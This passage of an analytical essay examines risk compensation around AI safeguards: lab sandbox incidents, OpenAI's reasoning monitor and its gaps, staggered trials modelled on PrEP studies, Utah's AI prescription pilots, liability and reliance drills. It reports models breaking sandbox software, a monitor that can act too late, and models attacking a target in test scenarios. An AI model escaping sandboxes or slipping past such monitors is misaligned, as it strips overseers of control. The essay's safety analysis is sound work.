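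Refusals can hide how capable a model is. Astra scored 63% on a biology test about practical laboratory problems, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Without refusals, Astra would probably have scored somewhere between the two, so a tester who ignored refusals could easily have judged the model safer than it was.

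This explains why testers turn refusals off, but not why a test would have an open route to the internet. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym on Astra, it used an updated version of the test that stays offline. It could still compare Astra with Sol, so that test, at least, seems not to have needed the connection. Other tests may benefit from internet access. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents to look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser, while experts supervised for safety. After 29 hours, Astra produced a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

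The need to measure dangerous abilities explains the missing refusals well, but misplaced trust in isolation better explains the missing barriers. Anthropic's testers did not knowingly accept the risk of an internet connection, so their case looks more like false security than deliberate compensation. Kroll and colleagues warn that people who simply accept an assurance that a failure is unlikely get "a false sense of control". To show compensation, we would need evidence that the same testers kept more protections on, or turned down dangerous tests, when they trusted the isolation less.

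After its incident, OpenAI separated risky work more strictly from the internet and designed the new barriers so that breaking through one would not be enough to get out. It now monitors every test in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

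Isolation that works now may fail against later models. In another OpenAI test, models tried to break through the kind of software that the company uses in its own barriers. Sol broke through one of 22 targets, and Astra broke through ten. OpenAI points out that several further layers surround this software, so breaking through it would not have been enough for Astra to escape. Still, a company that plans a riskier test because the last model stayed inside its sandbox may be relying on a barrier that the next model can break.

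Testers can't count on the model's own caution to make up for this either. When the UK institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall.

### Stopping a task and withdrawing a model

The companies' published rules offer little evidence that they treat the ability to withdraw a model as a reason to release it. OpenAI's framework gives five kinds of reason for thinking that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm: the model may be unable to act alone, have good values, follow instructions reliably, work under effective oversight, or lack the access it would need. The list doesn't include being able to withdraw the model. Google DeepMind's examples of safeguards include monitoring, auditing and limits on what a model can do, but not withdrawal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* doesn't mention withdrawal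 as a reason for releasing Astra either.

The ability to stop individual tasks helped to justify that release. While Astra works, a monitor reads its reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. OpenAI includes this monitor, a limited form of shutdown, among the several safeguards that its leaders judged sufficient for the launch. We don't know whether OpenAI would have released Astra without the monitor, and the company calls alignment its main defence against misbehaviour.

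The monitor also has limits that matter if users come to rely on it. It runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor responds. For some requests that customers' own software sends to the model, the monitor can raise an alert but can't stop the work automatically, because nothing links the separate requests into one conversation.

Companies have a good reason not to rely on withdrawing a released model to deal with the worst dangers. OpenAI chose the areas its framework covers partly because the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so withdrawing the model afterwards would be too late. Google DeepMind's rules also allow it to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if the benefits outweigh the risks. The company couldn't take the weights back once other people had copied them.

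Withdrawing a product is a much better remedy for milder harms, such as wrong answers or faulty code. Managers may well release products more readily because they know they can withdraw them, without ever saying so in a safety document.

### When developers hold back

OpenAI showed restraint in its response to the Hugging Face incident. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that models' abilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios.

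These pauses are evidence against the idea that developers already go as fast as they can regardless of the danger. In the economic models, a developer compensates for better safeguards only if fear of an accident was holding it back, and such fear seems to have held OpenAI back in the summer of 2026. A rule, public embarrassment or government pressure may have mattered as much as fear, but if better safeguards relieved any of these, the developer would compensate in a similar way.

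A pause suggests that a developer is cautious, but it also means that new safeguards can lead the developer to resume the paused work. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run once the new safety and security requirements were in place. If OpenAI would have restarted it within a few weeks anyway, the new protections mostly made the run safer. If it would otherwise have cancelled the run, any danger the run created was a result of having the safeguards.

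With the safeguards in place, OpenAI resumed paused work only in stages. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs, and it planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work at first.

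## How to measure and limit the offset

Nobody can observe what a programmer or a company would have done without a safeguard, but a trial can estimate it by giving the safeguard to some people before others. HIV prevention researchers have run such trials because they feared that people taking a protective drug would stop using condoms.

### A trial with staggered starts

Suppose a company with 60 programming teams introduces a rollback tool in stages, drawing lots to decide which 20 teams get it in month three, which 20 in month six and which 20 in month nine. If only the teams with the tool start setting their agents larger tasks, the tool is the likely reason, because a better AI model released in month four, for example, would reach all 60 teams at once. The company should assign the tool to whole teams rather than individual programmers, because colleagues share code and copy each other's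 habits.

For each team, it should record:

- exposure, such as the number of tasks and the hours agents spend on them
- autonomy, such as the share of actions that a person approved
- access, meaning which systems the agents can change and whether they can send anything outside the company
- total harm each month, to anyone, sorted by severity

Measuring harm per session isn't enough, because teams with the tool may run more sessions. If the total ignores severity, a large drop in lost files could hide an extra leak.

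Serious leaks will probably be too rare for 60 teams to reveal a difference, so the company can also count near misses, such as uploads of customer data that another barrier stopped. It can also plant fake customer records that agents have no reason to open, then count how often agents open them.

*Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) describes a trial with a similar design, called PROUD, which tested PrEP, a pill that protects against HIV infection. The trial randomly assigned 544 men to two groups: 275 could start the pill at once, and 269 had to wait a year. The two groups had similar numbers of sexual partners, though there was weak evidence that more men on the pill had sex without a condom with ten or more partners. New HIV infections were 86% lower in the group that could start at once, so any risk compensation was far too small to cancel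 the benefit.

These trials also show how missing data and self-reports can weaken the results. Many men in PROUD didn't complete their monthly questionnaires, especially in the waiting group. In *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 500 female sex workers in Senegal to immediate or delayed referral for PrEP. They planned for 10% to drop out, but could analyse only 308. They found no sign of compensation, and the women referred at once were more likely to report using condoms with all of their last three clients. But with so few women, the trial could easily have missed a modest increase in risk on other measures, and some women may have overstated their condom use. A software company can rely less on self-reports, because its logs record what people let their agents do.

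Trials also need a comparison group because being in a study may itself change how people behave. *Decrease in sexual risk behaviours after early initiation of antiretroviral therapy* reports that risky behaviour fell during a trial in Côte d'Ivoire whether or not people received early HIV treatment. Researchers who only compared behaviour before and after treatment might have attributed the fall to the treatment.

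It is hard to know how long to run the trial. Toh and colleagues note that recent studies of PrEP seem to find more risk compensation, perhaps because people have learned how well the drug works. Programmers may also need months to trust a rollback tool. But once the last 20 teams have it, the company has no teams left to compare them with. Keeping some teams waiting for longer would help, but it would also leave them unprotected during that time.

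This design won't work for decisions to release a model, because too few companies make them. A developer could instead write down what it would release if a planned safeguard failed its tests, and give the document to an outside auditor before testing begins. This would take little effort, but a developer could exaggerate the risk it would have taken without the safeguard, which would make the offset look smaller.

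### Visible and hidden safeguards

The staggered trial measures how much the safeguard reduces harm overall. To calculate the offset, we also need to know how much it would have reduced harm if nobody had changed their behaviour. We can measure this with a hidden version of the safeguard, because people can't respond to protection they don't know about.

Suppose total harm is 100 in teams without a safeguard, 28 in teams with a hidden one and 56 in teams with a visible one. The direct effect is a reduction of 72. Knowing about the safeguard adds back 28, so the offset is 39% (28/72).

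An ordinary drug trial can't measure the offset. Nobody knows who has the drug and who has the placebo, so both groups feel equally protected, and any compensation is about the same in both. Dunn and Glidden describe an attempt to get around this by comparing men who believed they had the drug with men who believed they had the placebo. Risky behaviour didn't grow any faster among those who believed they had the drug. But the comparison left out 1,429 men who made no guess, and people who guess differently may differ in other ways.

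Companies can most easily hide safeguards that work in the background, such as a block on certain network connections. Rollback is harder to hide because programmers need to know about it to use it themselves. A company could keep secret backups and have an engineer restore files when someone reports a loss, but other programmers would soon hear about it.

Hiding a safeguard involves some deception, though it doesn't make anyone less safe. The company could tell all the teams that some will get extra protection without saying which, much as patients agree to a trial knowing they may get a placebo. If somebody loses important work, the company should tell them about the copies before they spend a week rewriting it.

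Withholding a safeguard is more serious. *Do Women Using Long-Acting Reversible Contraception Reduce Condom Use* says that researchers can't ethically withhold a contraceptive that is part of normal care, even temporarily. Similarly, a company shouldn't take away checkpoints that its programmers already have. It can more easily justify delaying a new tool, particularly if it couldn't install it everywhere at once. Its customers never agreed to take part in the study, so every group should keep the protections that customers already rely on.

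### Caps on use and access

The simplest way to limit the offset is to limit how much use can grow. In the earlier example, rollback cut covered harm from 80 to 8 per thousand tasks and left uncovered harm at 20, which gave a break-even factor of 3.6. The company can't rely on that factor because it knows little about uncovered harm. But if it lets use no more than double, total harm will stay below its old level as long as uncovered harm is less than 64 per thousand tasks. Capping use at 1.5 times its original level raises that limit to 136, almost seven times the estimate.

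The company should cap agents' access as well as the number of tasks, because teams may use their allowance on the most valuable tasks, which may also be the ones that need customer records. For example, it could require separate approval before an agent can reach a new system. It also needs to set how closely people supervise the agents, since a cap calculated for supervised work won't limit risk as intended if people stop watching.

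The company should set the cap before the safeguard arrives. Afterwards, teams may have promised customers work that depends on agents running all night, and managers will find it much harder to say no. A tighter error budget introduced together with faster rollback works the same way.

The cap also prevents some useful work. People compensate most when they have a lot to gain, as *Notes on risk compensation* suggests for racing drivers, so those who compensate most will also lose the most under a cap. They may also try hardest to get around it, perhaps by using agents on personal accounts that the company can't see.

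### Utah's AI prescriptions

A company can instead raise the cap in stages as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, the health company Nolla began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system can choose only from approved creams and other skin treatments, and it must refuse severe cases or refer them.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events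 and written approval from the state.

However, a clean record can't rule out rare harm. If the true rate of serious harm were 3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 patients (0.97^100). So after 100 patients without serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients, so it falls to about 0.6% after 500 such patients. Nolla would need about 30,000 patients with no serious harm to get it down to 1 in 10,000.

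Suppose the AI seriously harms one patient in 2,000. There is a 78% chance that none of the first 500 patients would be seriously harmed, but if the service grew to 100,000 patients, about 50 would be. Monthly samples might not help much. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checked 100, the sample would include one of these cases about every 20 months, and the pilot lasts only 12. Patients would probably report some of the harm, but not harm they failed to connect with the treatment.

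Even these bounds are slightly optimistic. Two physicians checked the first 100 prescriptions in advance, so the results for those patients measure the safety of the AI with physician review, not the AI alone. If the 500 patients include the first 100, the AI will have treated only 400 without prior approval, and the bound for those is about 0.75%.

The agreement target may not limit Nolla much either. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports the company's claim that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A high rate of agreement on ordinary acne is also little evidence of how the system would handle an unusual patient whom the treatment would injure.

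It is reasonable to accept this uncertainty for acne treatment, because a bad reaction to a cream is usually mild and the patient can stop using it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. After a severe adverse event, the system must return to full physician review.

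The state has already tightened the stages in an older pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medicines. This is an improvement because a good overall record might have included only five prescriptions from a riskier group, and five prescriptions without harm can't rule out a harm rate as high as 45%.

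Staging has drawbacks. Physicians have to spend time reviewing prescriptions that are nearly all fine, and patients who could benefit have to wait. There is also pressure to move to the next stage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to switch soon to fully automated refills, although 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had called for a halt to the pilot.

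### Making the decision-maker pay

Caps require somebody to decide how much use is acceptable. Liability leaves that decision to the company but makes it pay for the harm to others. The company already bears the covered harm, but its customers bear the harm from leaks unless the law makes the company pay. Suppose a company's first thousand tasks are worth 110 to it, and the next four batches of a thousand are worth 50, 25, 12 and 5. It runs each batch only if the batch is worth more than the harm the company has to pay for.

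| | Company's cost per thousand tasks | Tasks it runs | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback, not liable for leaks | 80 | 1,000 | 100 |
| No rollback, liable for leaks | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rollback, not liable for leaks | 8 | 4,000 | 112 |
| Rollback, liable for leaks | 28 | 2,000 | 56 |

The rollback tool backfires unless the company is liable for the harm. A liable company still doubles its use, but only because the extra tasks are worth more than all the harm they cause.

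Liability works only if victims can trace the harm. If customers traced one leak in ten to the company, it would expect to pay 2 per thousand tasks instead of 20, and it would go back to running 4,000 tasks. Liability is also weak against disasters that would cost more than the company owns. Insurance can ensure that victims get paid, but it creates moral hazard unless the premium rises with the company's use and carelessness. Heavy liability may also make companies hide accidents or abandon useful products.

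Nolla's contract with the state, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. The state also requires its pilots to carry insurance that covers AI or to self-insure. Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name, which gives patients somebody to hold responsible, but this will do little to restrain expansion if the company decides how fast to grow and the physician bears much of the blame.

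### Drills for human supervisors

Safety arguments often rely on people catching a certain share of an AI system's mistakes. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing whether they do. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly adds a mistake to the AI's advice and checks whether the user notices, much as companies test their own staff with fake scam emails. Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers was similar, but it took place in a paid study rather than in people's normal jobs.

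To run a drill, the organisation first chooses a mistake that users could catch on their own, then checks that the drill can't cause real damage. In one example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical error. If the doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the software blocks it. Afterwards the organisation looks for side effects and helps people who missed the error, starting with a simple warning. Hunter and colleagues would never run such drills on live nuclear command systems, where any false information is too dangerous.

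Drills can give people experience of failures they would otherwise almost never see. If an organisation runs the same drills before and after adding a safeguard, they can also reveal a decline in supervision. Measuring this takes many drills. If a team catches 10 of 20 planted mistakes, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If one in a thousand actions is a drill, a programmer who approves 100 actions a day would meet one every ten working days, and a team of ten would need about a month to complete 20.

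Drills can also make staff anxious or too suspicious of good advice, and some may switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. We don't yet know how well drills work. Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial with about 150 medical students but don't report one. A team that passes its drills may also feel entitled to give its agents more access, which would make the drill another safeguard that people compensate for.

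### Safety cases that lapse

A safety case can limit compensation if permission to use the system ends when use exceeds what the case assumed. A case for a coding agent might assume at most 5,000 tasks a week, no access to customer records and human approval of every outgoing email. The company would track all three automatically. If use broke any of these limits, the company would have to return to them until reviewers had accepted a new argument.

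Nolla's contract has some of these features. It lasts 12 months, covers only the services in the company's proposal, and requires all parties to sign any change. A numerical limit would also catch gradual growth in use, which the AI companies' release rules can miss.

The limit should return use to its earlier level rather than switch the whole system off, which could also do harm if people had come to depend on it. The main drawback is the work of writing and reviewing new cases. If limits are too tight, reviewers will get so many requests that they start approving them automatically, like users who are tired of permission prompts. Companies may also learn to keep the measured numbers low, for instance by combining ten small tasks into one large one.

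### Whether to withhold a safeguard

The economist Albert Hirschman gave good reasons to distrust the argument that a safeguard should be withheld because people may respond to it by taking more risk. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined two centuries of opposition to reform and identified a recurring claim that trying to improve something will make it worse, which he called the "perversity thesis". Critics had said this about the French Revolution, votes for ordinary people and help for the poor. Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but he thought critics predicted it far too readily and that side effects usually leave some of the benefit in place.

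His criticism fits the history of safety rules fairly well. Seat belt laws, PrEP and probably child-resistant caps reduced harm overall, though levees on empty land and perhaps the anti-lock brakes in Munich's taxis did not. So the general claim that safeguards backfire has often been wrong, but it could still be right about a particular safeguard.

Withholding a safeguard makes sense only if fear of the harm it prevents is holding people back now and they have room to expand their use a great deal. Much of the remaining danger must also be of a kind the safeguard doesn't cover, and there must be no other way to limit use. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a company that can refuse its teams a rollback tool can usually give them the tool and cap the number of tasks.

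A few reckless users don't justify withholding rollback either. Suppose three in ten teams quadruple their use after getting rollback and the others carry on as before. Average use rises 1.9-fold, but total harm falls from 100 to 53. Those three teams would have to multiply their use by about ten before total harm passed 100. Withholding rollback would also leave the seven careful teams with all of their original losses.

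The case for withholding a safeguard is stronger if the extra use it encourages could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory would run a very dangerous test only because it trusts its sandbox. If the sandbox isn't good enough, the laboratory shouldn't run that test, but it should still use the sandbox for the tests it already runs. It could also install a stronger sandbox but not treat it as a reason to run riskier tests until outsiders had tried to break it.
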